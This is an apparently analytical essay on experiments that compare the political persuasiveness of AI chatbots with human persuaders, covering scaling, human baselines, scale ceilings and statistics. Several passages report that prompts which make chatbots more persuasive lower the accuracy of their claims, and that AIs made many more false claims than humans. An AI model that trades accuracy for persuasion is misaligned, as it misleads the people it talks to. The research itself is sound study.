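Hackenburg and colleagues report the trade-off in the *Science* experiments as an average over issues. Their data could support a proper test of whether it depends on how familiar the issue is, because thousands of people discussed hundreds of issues with AIs whose prompts were randomly assigned. Researchers would need to rate each issue for familiarity, then check whether the information prompt increases persuasion more and reduces accuracy more on the less familiar ones. They should also have people check a sample of the claims that scored near 50.

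### Ten issues out of ten

Differences between issues matter less when comparing who persuades better. In the contest between AI and expert humans, AI was more persuasive on all ten issues. If both sides had been equally likely to win each issue, AI would have won all ten only about once in a thousand tries, so an unlucky choice of one or two issues can't explain the result.

Even if the ten issues on which AI won had been a random sample of political issues, the result would be compatible with AI losing on up to about a quarter of all issues, since an AI that wins on 74% of issues would win on all ten about 5% of the time. Researchers don't choose issues at random, though. They tend to avoid subjects on which hardly anyone changes their views, and on those, AI and humans might do equally badly.

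The size of AI's lead is also less certain than its existence. AI could lead by 6 pp on an issue that people rarely think about but by only 1 pp on abortion. To estimate how many minds a chatbot would change, an organisation needs results on its own issue, or at least on one with similar salience, polarisation, strength of opinion and public knowledge.

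## Which humans should AI be compared with?

Whether AI is "more persuasive than humans" depends on who the humans are and what the two sides have in common. In the contest with expert humans, AI's lead was 8.2 percentage points over people picked at random and 4.1 over specially coached debaters. If a human and an AI each write 200 words on the same issue, the difference in persuasiveness comes from the writing. Comparing a chatbot with a finished campaign video can help a campaign estimate what it might gain by switching to the chatbot, but the two differ in much more than their arguments.

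### Written messages

In the static-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 24 models with ten texts, one per issue, that researchers had written for an earlier experiment. About 1,300 people each read one of these ten texts. The human and AI texts were similar in length, and none of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human texts.

This comparison was somewhat hard on the AI, because the human texts had already proved persuasive and nobody had tested or selected the AI texts. It's also imprecise. Messages varied in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 3.42 pp, even after allowing for differences between models and issues. If human texts vary as much, using only ten of them gives the human average a margin of error of

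1.96 × 3.42 / √10 ≈ 2.1 pp

before counting any chance differences between readers. On the static scaling curve, 2.1 pp is worth about a fivefold increase in parameters, so a different ten texts could noticeably change which models look "human-level".

Comparing AI with many ordinary writers avoids relying on a few texts. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* compared messages from early GPT models with messages from crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for money) and found them about equally persuasive. But crowd workers may put little effort into an argument, so this result shows only that AI writes as persuasively as an average person doing a quick paid task.

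*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used professionals instead. Eight US political consultants wrote 18 messages for and against three positions. These were that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 got nearly the same instructions. The study had 4,955 American participants.

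GPT-4's ordinary messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 pp when arguing for the positions and by 2.4 pp when arguing against them. Most of that lead came from right-leaning messages. Averaging the published results gives a lead of 4.6 pp for right-leaning messages and 0.8 pp for left-leaning ones, and none of the three differences for left-leaning messages was significant.

All eight consultants were Democrats. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the consultants hadn't written shorter messages for the right-leaning positions, but they could still have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. The left-leaning messages are therefore the fairer test, and on those the result was close to a tie. Consultants also usually work in teams, over weeks, and on slogans or speeches rather than texts of 8 to 12 sentences.

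### A conversation against a campaign video

A campaign considering a chatbot may care more about whether it outperforms the campaign's advertising than about whether AI writes better paragraphs than people do. Chen, Kalla and Le compared a chatbot with video messages in the first of their two experiments, which had 12,988 of the 19,145 participants. Some people talked with an AI about college tuition for illegal immigrants, while others watched a 30–60 second video of a human advocate on the same issue.

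The AI conversations raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The 6.8-point gap has a margin of error of at most about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap doesn't show that the AI made better arguments than the advocate in the video, because the AI could also say more and answer questions. The chatbot wrote 614 words in the median conversation, while the advocate had time for only 75 to 150 at a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute.

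The AI's extra time and its chance to respond are more likely explanations for its lead over expert humans than the switch from video to text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which video was slightly more persuasive than text. A fairer test of the arguments would give a human the same chat window, or limit the AI to one message with as many words as the video.

The extra time also matters to a campaign. Reading 614 words and typing replies takes several minutes, so the video may well have had a larger effect per minute of attention.

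The minimum wage comparison is weaker. Because of a technical fault, people who should have seen a human video opposing the $15 wage saw a blank page, and the researchers moved them into the control group. For the human result, they used their own earlier study, in which a similar video had shifted 9.7% of people.

The participants in the two studies differed slightly, so the researchers reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones on ten characteristics. This lowered the human effect from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points, against 13.6 for AI, and doubled the AI's lead from 3.9 to 7.7 points. The change is surprisingly large, since the researchers describe the differences between the samples as small. The reported standard error also halved, although reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise.

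Even with the original figure, the AI's lead is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 3.4 points. But participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, and reweighting can only correct for characteristics that both studies measured. The immigration result is much better evidence that AI was more persuasive than the video.

The second experiment, with 6,157 people, had no human comparison group because the researchers thought the older models had already surpassed humans. The table compares the models in both experiments, in percentage points of people won over.

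| | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: models | Sonnet 4 | 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 |
| Immigration | 22.4 | 20.9 | 19.0 | 18.8 |
| Minimum wage | 15.9 | 14.1 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Second experiment: models | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
| Both issues combined | 18.7 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 11.8 |

Claude came first each time, and Grok came last or next to last. GPT-5 nearly tied with Claude once, when the models in the second experiment argued against a policy. Many of the gaps between models could be due to chance. Claude's lead over Grok on immigration, for instance, is about as large as its margin of error. The ranking is more convincing than any single gap because the order was similar across issues and experiments.

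The figures can't show whether Claude improved between the two experiments, because everyone in the second one started out opposed to the chatbot's position. They do show that the choice of model didn't determine whether the chatbot beat the immigration video, since even Grok beat it by 5.3 points.

### Paying people to persuade

A human and an AI in the same chat window use the same medium and have the same chance to respond, but the human also needs a reason to try. So in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders extra when they succeeded.

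In the experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with one of 354 human persuaders, whose task was to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

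People chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders, a lead of 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). These percentages aren't persuasive effects, because quiz takers would often have picked the same answer anyway. Comparing accuracy with the people who took the quiz alone gives a better idea of the influence:

| Persuader's task | Claude | Humans |
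|---|---|---|
| Argue for the right answer | +12.2 points | +7.8 points |
| Argue for the wrong answer | −15.1 points | −7.8 points |

By this measure, Claude had about 1.5 times as much influence as the humans when it argued for the truth and about twice as much when it argued for a falsehood.

DeepSeek v3 did less well than Claude. It had no significant overall lead over humans (62.6% against 59.3%), though it did better than them at arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues tested it in a later study without human persuaders, so they compared it with the humans from the first study on the types of question both studies used. This makes the comparison less reliable than the one between Claude and humans.

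A bonus gives people a reason to try, but it doesn't make them experts. The human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, and Claude wrote 70. Someone who gives an answer without arguing for it is a weak comparison for AI.

Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first to about four on the tenth. The humans stayed equally effective throughout. Claude's persuasiveness fell most steeply when it argued for wrong answers, and people who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments followed its advice less afterwards. An experiment with only one question would have shown a much larger lead for Claude than an experiment with ten.

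### Averaging over different humans

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined the twelve AI–human comparisons that met its criteria by May 2025, with 17,422 participants in total. It expressed each difference in standard deviations so that results from different scales could be compared. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (−0.048 to 0.093). On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be half a point (−1.2 to 2.3).

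AI and humans may still not be equally persuasive everywhere, since an estimated 76% of the variation between the results was more than chance would produce. The twelve comparisons included an earlier version of the quiz experiment, crowd-written policy messages and the video study from which Chen, Kalla and Le took their minimum-wage figure. The average therefore probably combines results against human persuaders of very different skill.

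The researchers didn't test whether the type of human explained the variation. The average is also weak evidence about current AI, because the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The meta-analysis includes earlier work from both teams, so its result isn't independent of theirs.

### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find humans who could persuade people better than AI, in a study published in June 2026 and later revised. They compared several groups of human persuaders, including experts, with leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. They matched each participant at random with a human or an AI and didn't say which.

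| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
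| 43 coached debaters | £30 | about 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The random laypeople came from Prolific and roughly represented the UK population. The tournament winners also came from Prolific. In their tournament, 1,154 people held 9,475 persuasive conversations in four knockout rounds over three weeks, and the researchers invited about the top tenth.

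Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions, and 11 had won continental titles. The debaters also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue, so they could pick the ones they expected to do best with. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

The persuaders also had good financial incentives. The best random laypeople could earn an extra £10, while the top four in each of the other groups won between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned £15 per conversation multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI, so someone 60% as persuasive as the AI would get £9, close to what these two groups averaged.

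It's hard to say which of these advantages helped, because the groups differed in talent, pay, practice and preparation, and the researchers didn't assign those at random. Tournament winners were 2.5 pp more persuasive than random laypeople, for example, but they also had better pay and three hours of practice. The canvassers had already had thousands of conversations, yet they did only about as well as the tournament winners. Much of a canvasser's experience is face to face, though, and may not carry over to typing.

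Coaching is the exception, because the same debaters took part before and after it. In two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the participant's view. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance.

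In the same analysis, AI's lead was 6.0 before the debaters were coached and 4.1 after. The table shows a smaller fall, from 4.6 to 4.1, because the 4.6 comes from a different analysis, and this makes coaching look even less useful. The fall from 6.0 to 4.1 is bigger than the debaters' own improvement, so part of it seems to come from AI doing slightly worse in the second study.

### Could one brilliant human win?

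Group averages could hide a few people who were more persuasive than the AI. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader, counting the returning debaters twice. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

That result is weaker evidence about individuals than about groups. Elite debaters held about 18 conversations each. With a residual standard deviation of 18.5, the margin of error on one person's effect is around 8.5 pp, so even an excellent score could be luck. The researchers therefore pulled each person's estimate towards their group's average. This keeps lucky people from looking exceptional, but it also makes truly exceptional persuaders look more ordinary.

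Without the adjustment that pulls individual estimates toward the average, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would be expected to produce about 16. So the sample probably included few people who were more persuasive than the AI. The experiment included no politicians or salespeople, so it doesn't show whether a rare one could persuade better than the AI.

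### Typing without pasting, to strangers

The debaters lost with copying and pasting disabled, and persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human messages, but they also meant that a debater with pages of research had to retype anything she wanted to use.

Real campaign staff might do better than these debaters because they can paste prepared answers, which the debaters were not allowed to do. This ban probably mattered, since the AI only tied with the coached debaters when it was held to human length and speed.

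Adjusting for the number of claims gives a similar result. With that adjustment, human persuaders were 0.9 pp less persuasive than the AI (interval −3.0 to 1.1), or 1.4 pp more persuasive (−0.1 to 3.0) when the slowed-down AI was included. So there's no clear sign that each of the AI's claims was more persuasive than each of the humans'. The AI's advantage seems to be that it can make many more claims, though the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random.

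Speech would remove some of that advantage. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to type a 54-word reply. Speaking at 150 words a minute, they could have said nearly 240 words in that time, close to the AI's average reply of 294. Debaters and canvassers also lose their tone of voice and their presence in a text chat. Nobody has run this contest in speech, and it isn't certain that voice and presence would help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which adding attentive, non-judgemental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive.

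The persuaders and participants were also strangers to each other. This makes the comparison reasonable for a campaign whose volunteers text people they have never met. It's a poor guide to how persuasive a friend or family doctor would be on the same subject, because people already have reasons to trust them. An AI that beats a stranger by 5 percentage points could still be less persuasive than a friend or relative.

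The experiment also didn't test professionals' skill at getting people to listen in the first place. Tadepalli makes this point about AI persuasion in general, arguing that AI can win a debate without being able to make people pay attention. Canvassers spend much of the day persuading people not to shut the door, but the participants here were paid to stay. The canvassers also lost the contest over charitable donations under the same conditions.

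### Moving the point where AI passes humans

On a scaling chart, a human baseline is a horizontal line, and AI passes "human level" where the curve crosses it. Subtracting a human effect *h* from the curve gives AI's lead:

lead = (*a* − *h*) + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

Comparing AI with more persuasive humans makes *h* larger and lowers the whole curve by the same amount. The slope *b* doesn't change, so tenfold more compute adds the same number of percentage points whether the humans are crowd workers or world champions.

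The crossing point can move a very long way, however. Random laypeople had an effect of 4.7 pp and elite debaters 8.3, a gap of 3.6 pp. The *Science* experiments found a gain of 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, so the crossing point moves by

3.6 / 1.59 ≈ 2.3 orders of magnitude

or about 180 times as much compute. In the earlier table of models, Qwen1.5-7B had an effect of 5.44 pp and Llama 3 405B had 8.70. Read literally, a small model from early 2024 would already beat laypeople, and it would take one with over 200 times the compute to beat the debaters.

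This is only an illustration, because it combines two studies. The scaling curve comes from other models, a mixture of prompts and mostly other issues, while the debaters argued positions they had chosen themselves. The contest with humans tested only leading models, and all of them beat every human group, so it contains no crossing point. Finding one would require testing small and large models in the same experiment as the humans.

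Even then, the answer would be imprecise, because the curve is so flat. The interval around the slope (1.07 to 2.13 pp) allows for about 50 to 2,300 times as much compute. The debaters' effect is also uncertain (6.8 to 9.7 pp), and that range alone covers a 67-fold difference in compute at the average slope. Showing that "AI reached expert level with this model" therefore requires much more precise estimates than showing that AI is ahead.

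Reporting results as ratios can make the slope seem to depend on which humans the AI is compared with. The same 1.59 pp gain is 34% of a layperson's effect but 19% of an elite debater's.

### Accuracy needs a human comparison too

Some models in the contest were more accurate than the humans, and others were far less accurate. As with persuasion, the result could depend on which humans the models are compared with. A debater who has researched an issue for eight hours may make fewer mistakes than a volunteer who has only read a leaflet.

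The comparison should also include the number of claims. Coached debaters made 54% more claims, but this was only 1.6 more per conversation, which implies they went from about three to between four and five. The AI made about 37. If both sides got one claim in five wrong, a participant would hear about one false claim from a coached debater and more than seven from the AI.

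## What happens when participants already agree?

AI's lead over human persuaders depended on how much participants already agreed, as well as on who the human persuaders were. In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a lead of 8.7 percentage points for participants at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. They suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to change. Such a ceiling effect can also make a scaling curve look flatter than it would with participants who agreed less at first.

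### Why a rating might not move

Because the scale stops at 100, someone who rates a policy at 95 can move up by only 5 points, however good the argument. She may become much more certain of her view, but the slider can't record that.

A person who starts at 30 and stays there had plenty of room to agree more. She may be someone no argument would move, or the model may not have been persuasive enough to move her when a better persuader would have. The ceiling that the static-message study predicted from its task-completion scores is a limit of the second kind.

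In a table of results, each of these limits appears as a small effect. To tell them apart, researchers can ask a question that leaves more room at the top of the response scale or use a more effective persuader. If neither changes participants' answers, their views are probably settled. In the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that there are hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. If those theories are right, the scaling curve will eventually level off even with a perfect response scale.

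### Equal ability, smaller gap

Suppose a weak model closes 10% of the distance between a person's first rating and full agreement, and a strong model closes 20%.

| First rating | Weak model | Strong model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +5 | +10 | 5 points |
| 80 | +2 | +4 | 2 points |

The strong model is twice as persuasive in both rows, but the gap between the models shrinks from 5 points among people who start at 50 to 2 points among people who start at 80. If the strong model used 100 times as much compute, the slope of the scaling curve would be 2.5 points per tenfold increase in compute for the first group and only 1 point for the second.

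The general formula is

effect = *k* × (100 − first rating)

where *k* is the share of the distance that the model closes. If this formula holds, a sample whose first ratings average 60 instead of 50 will produce effects and slopes that are a fifth smaller. The slope of 1.59 pp from the *Science* experiments would become about 1.27 pp with no change in the models.

Proportional closing is only an assumption, but some results fit it. In the *Science* experiments, the most persuasive conversations were an estimated 69% more effective than the average conversation overall (15.9 pp against 9.4) and 74% more effective among people who initially disagreed (26.5 pp against 15.2). Their advantage in percentage points varied more, from 6.5 overall to 11.3 among people who initially disagreed. If the gain from model size is also proportional, it would be about 2.6 pp per tenfold increase in compute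 among people who initially disagreed.

The contest with expert humans also fits fairly well. Suppose participants' first ratings followed a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25.7, the spread that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. The 25th and 75th percentiles would then be about 33 and 67. Someone at 67 has about half as much room to rise as someone at 33, so AI's lead should fall from 8.7 to about 4.3 pp. The reported lead was 3.7 pp, so a lack of room could explain most of the fall.

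Participants who already agree have less room to move up the slider, but that may not fully explain why AI's lead was smaller among them. Its lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0), and knowing more doesn't in itself limit how far someone can move, though knowledgeable people may also have started closer to the top.

### When supporters move more

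In two of the experiments in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, messages had larger effects on people who already agreed more. Americans read messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in favour of a public smoking ban or an assault weapons ban. For every extra point of initial support, the effect was 0.05 points larger (95% interval 0.02 to 0.08). By that estimate, someone who started at 80 moved 3 points further than someone who started at 20, despite having only 20 points left to move instead of 80. Under proportional closing, the person who started at 20 would have moved further. The 3-point difference is large, given that the average effects were only 3.6 points for the smoking ban and 1.8 for the weapons ban.

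One explanation is that opponents of these bans had firmer views than supporters, so they were harder to persuade whatever the message said. But human-written messages arguing for the same policies showed no such pattern. The analysis was also exploratory, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It still shows that researchers should check that proportional closing holds before correcting their results for it.

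### Ratings that drift by themselves

In most of these experiments, opponents moved more than supporters. Vargiu and Nai point out the same pattern in the election study, where chatbots had the strongest effects on people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate. This pattern doesn't prove a ceiling effect, because it can appear even when a chatbot persuades everyone equally.

A person's first rating reflects their usual opinion plus some chance influences, such as a careless drag of the slider or a news story they read that morning. Among people who give a low rating, such as 20, chance lowered more of the ratings than it raised. When these people answer again, their average tends to be closer to everyone else's, an effect called regression to the mean.

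Suppose the average rating is 50 and people keep, on average, 80% of their distance from it. Those who start at 20 will drift up to 26 without any persuasion, and those who start at 80 will drift down to 74. Now add a chatbot that raises everyone by 9 points:

| | Start at 20 | Start at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Change with a neutral chat | +6 | −6 |
| Change with the persuasive chatbot | +15 | +3 |
| Persuasive effect | 9 | 9 |

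In the raw changes, opponents appear to have moved five times as far as supporters. Researchers can correct this with a control group if they compare people with similar first ratings. Subtracting the control group's overall average change would not remove the distortion, because that average is zero if equal numbers start at 20 and 80.

Researchers can do this for all starting points at once with an equation like the one in the first section, plus one term:

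second rating = *a* + *b* × treated + *c* × first rating + *d* × treated × first rating

The *c* term absorbs regression to the mean, and *d* shows whether the persuasive effect changes with the starting point. Under proportional closing, *d* equals −*k*, which is −0.1 for the weak model above. The GPT messages about the two bans had a *d* of +0.05.

Raw changes can mislead at the top of a scale, as the Canadian election experiment shows. Lin and colleagues asked people how likely they were to vote. After Carney supporters chatted with the pro-Carney chatbot, the answer rose by 5.4 points among those who had started below 100% and fell by 1.2 points among those who had started at 100%. The fall probably reflects random variation in people's answers, which can only go down from 100%, rather than the chatbot discouraging committed voters. Similar variation probably accounts for some of the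 5.4-point rise.

The US experiment also compared people whose chatbot supported their own candidate with people whose chatbot supported the opponent. Both groups were equally subject to regression to the mean, so it cancels out. The table shows the differences in voting likelihood between the two groups, in points.

| | Started below 100% | Started at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 4.0 (1.2 to 6.9) | 0.8 (0.1 to 1.5) |
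| Harris supporters | 5.2 (2.3 to 8.0) | 0.5 (0.1 to 1.0) |

The median first answer was 100%, so at least half of each group couldn't give a higher answer afterward. This is the clearest sign of a scale limit in any of these studies. The small differences in the last column can only come from people whose answers fell more after talking with the opposing chatbot.

A longer scale wouldn't help when participants already say they are 100% certain to vote, because nobody can be more than certain. But some of them won't vote, so a chatbot could still affect their turnout without changing their answers.

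### Opponents and supporters are different people

A control group removes drift, but it doesn't make opponents and supporters comparable, because experiments randomly assign the chatbot and not participants' initial opinions. People who oppose a policy may differ from its supporters in party, age or knowledge, and they may have heard fewer of the arguments for it. Any of these differences could make them easier or harder to persuade, even if both groups had the same room to move on the scale.

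In their second experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le had the chatbot argue against each participant's prior view. Everyone therefore had at least three steps of a five-point scale ahead of them. These are the results on college tuition for illegal immigrants, as the percentage of people won over:

| Model | Opponents, persuaded to support | Supporters, persuaded to oppose |
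|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 | 4.9 |

Every model was far more successful with opponents than with supporters, and a lack of room on the scale can't explain the difference. The gap between Claude and Grok was 12.3 points among opponents and 2.2 among supporters. So when the effect is small, the differences between models can be small too, wherever people start on the scale. GPT-5 came first among supporters, but its lead over Claude there could easily be due to chance.

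The models may have been better at arguing for the policy, or its opponents may have been easier to persuade. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a participant's opinion determined which side the chatbot took.

On the minimum wage, supporters moved further than opponents on the full scale (0.56 to 0.70 steps, compared with 0.32 to 0.52), but fewer of them changed sides (10% to 16%, compared with 13% to 20%). As in the first experiment, many supporters probably started too far from the other side to cross over.

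### Making room, and what it costs

Choosing issues with moderate average support, as both scaling studies did at least in part, limits the results to issues of that kind. It also doesn't ensure that every participant's rating has room to rise. If a chatbot raises each rating by 10 points, up to a maximum of 100, the average rise is 10 points when everyone starts at 50, but only 7.5 when half start at 5 and half at 95.

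If a chatbot argues against each person's prior view, everybody has room to move toward its position. But this design doesn't measure the average effect of a campaign for a policy, which also reaches people who already support it. If 60% of the public are supporters who would move 3 points and 40% are opponents who would move 15, the campaign's average effect is 7.8 points. An experiment in which the chatbot argues only with opponents would measure an effect of 15 points, and would miss any success in getting supporters to act. Chen, Kalla and Le also allowed no neutral answers, so people without an opinion had to pick a side for the chatbot to argue against.

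How researchers average the groups also matters. Claude's combined result in that experiment, 18.7%, is almost exactly the plain average of its results in four groups (supporters and opponents on each of the two issues). Far fewer people opposed a $15 minimum wage than supported it (perhaps a sixth as many, judging by the margins of error), but the two groups counted about equally. The combined figure therefore doesn't describe the participants as a whole, let alone the public.

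Researchers can instead keep everyone and report results by starting attitude. This preserves the original population but requires many more people. With 1,000 people per model and the unexplained standard deviation of 18.5 used earlier, the gap between two models has a margin of error of 1.6 pp. If researchers split the sample in half by first rating, the margin is 2.3 pp for the gap in each half and 3.2 pp for the difference between those gaps. An experiment of that size would probably miss the drop from 5 points to 2 in the first example.

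Small groups were also a concern for the referees of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One pointed out that only 99 people were strong opponents of the psychedelics measure, and warned that testing many groups and outcomes produces some significant results by chance. Lin and colleagues later added a correction for this. In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics, and starting attitude was one of only two that clearly affected AI's lead after a similar correction. (Knowledge of the issue was the other.)

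Nai and Vargiu suggested leaving out participants who already gave their candidate the highest possible rating and then talked with a chatbot on the same side. That would remove people whose ratings couldn't rise, but it would keep those at 98, who had almost no room to move up. The result would also no longer apply to a candidate's most loyal voters.

Researchers can also measure how strongly people hold their views. Two people can both answer 80, one after a moment's thought and the other after years of campaigning. If researchers ask about confidence before the chat, they can check whether people with firm views move less than others who start at the same point. Argyle and colleagues asked about confidence only after the treatment, when the message or conversation could already have changed it. Their measure is still useful as an outcome because it can reveal that someone at 100 has become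 more certain, but it can't reliably show how firm her view was beforehand.

Asking participants beforehand how confident they are lengthens the survey, and a person who has just said she is very confident may be more reluctant to change her answer. Confidence also isn't randomly assigned, so more and less confident participants will differ in other ways.

### Less persuasion, the same errors

When participants already agree, they have little room to move further, which shrinks differences in persuasion between prompts but not differences in accuracy. Suppose an AI given a plain prompt closes 10% of the distance to full agreement, and 80% of its claims are accurate. Given an information prompt, it closes 20%, and 65% of its claims are accurate.

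| First rating | Extra persuasion from the information prompt | Lost accuracy | Accuracy lost per extra pp of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 pp | 15 points | 3 points |
| 80 | 2 pp | 15 points | 7.5 points |

The same two prompts seem to involve a much worse trade-off when people start at 80, because each point of persuasion comes with more than twice the loss of accuracy. With 500 people per prompt, the margin of error on the difference in persuasion would be about 2.3 pp, so the 2 pp gain would probably not be statistically significant. The researchers might then wrongly conclude that the information prompt makes the chatbot less accurate without making it more persuasive.

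Within one experiment, random assignment gives both prompts a similar mix of supporters and opponents. If participants already agree and have little room to move further, this can hide one prompt's advantage in persuasion but is unlikely to create one. Random assignment doesn't balance participants across studies, however. If one study's participants start at 50 on average and another's at 80, the studies could produce different estimates of the trade-off even if they used identical chatbots.

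In Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment, the information prompt won over 14.0% of people on the minimum wage, compared with 13.7% for the plain prompt, and 15.8% on tuition, compared with 18.4%. A lack of room to move people toward the chatbot's position is unlikely to explain the information prompt's poor results, because everybody started on the opposite side.

Accuracy rates also have a ceiling. In the warning-label experiment, 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed the fact-check, so its rate could rise by at most 4.3 percentage points. When chatbots are already this accurate, making one much more careful could barely raise its rate, but a drop in the rate would be easy to see if it became careless.
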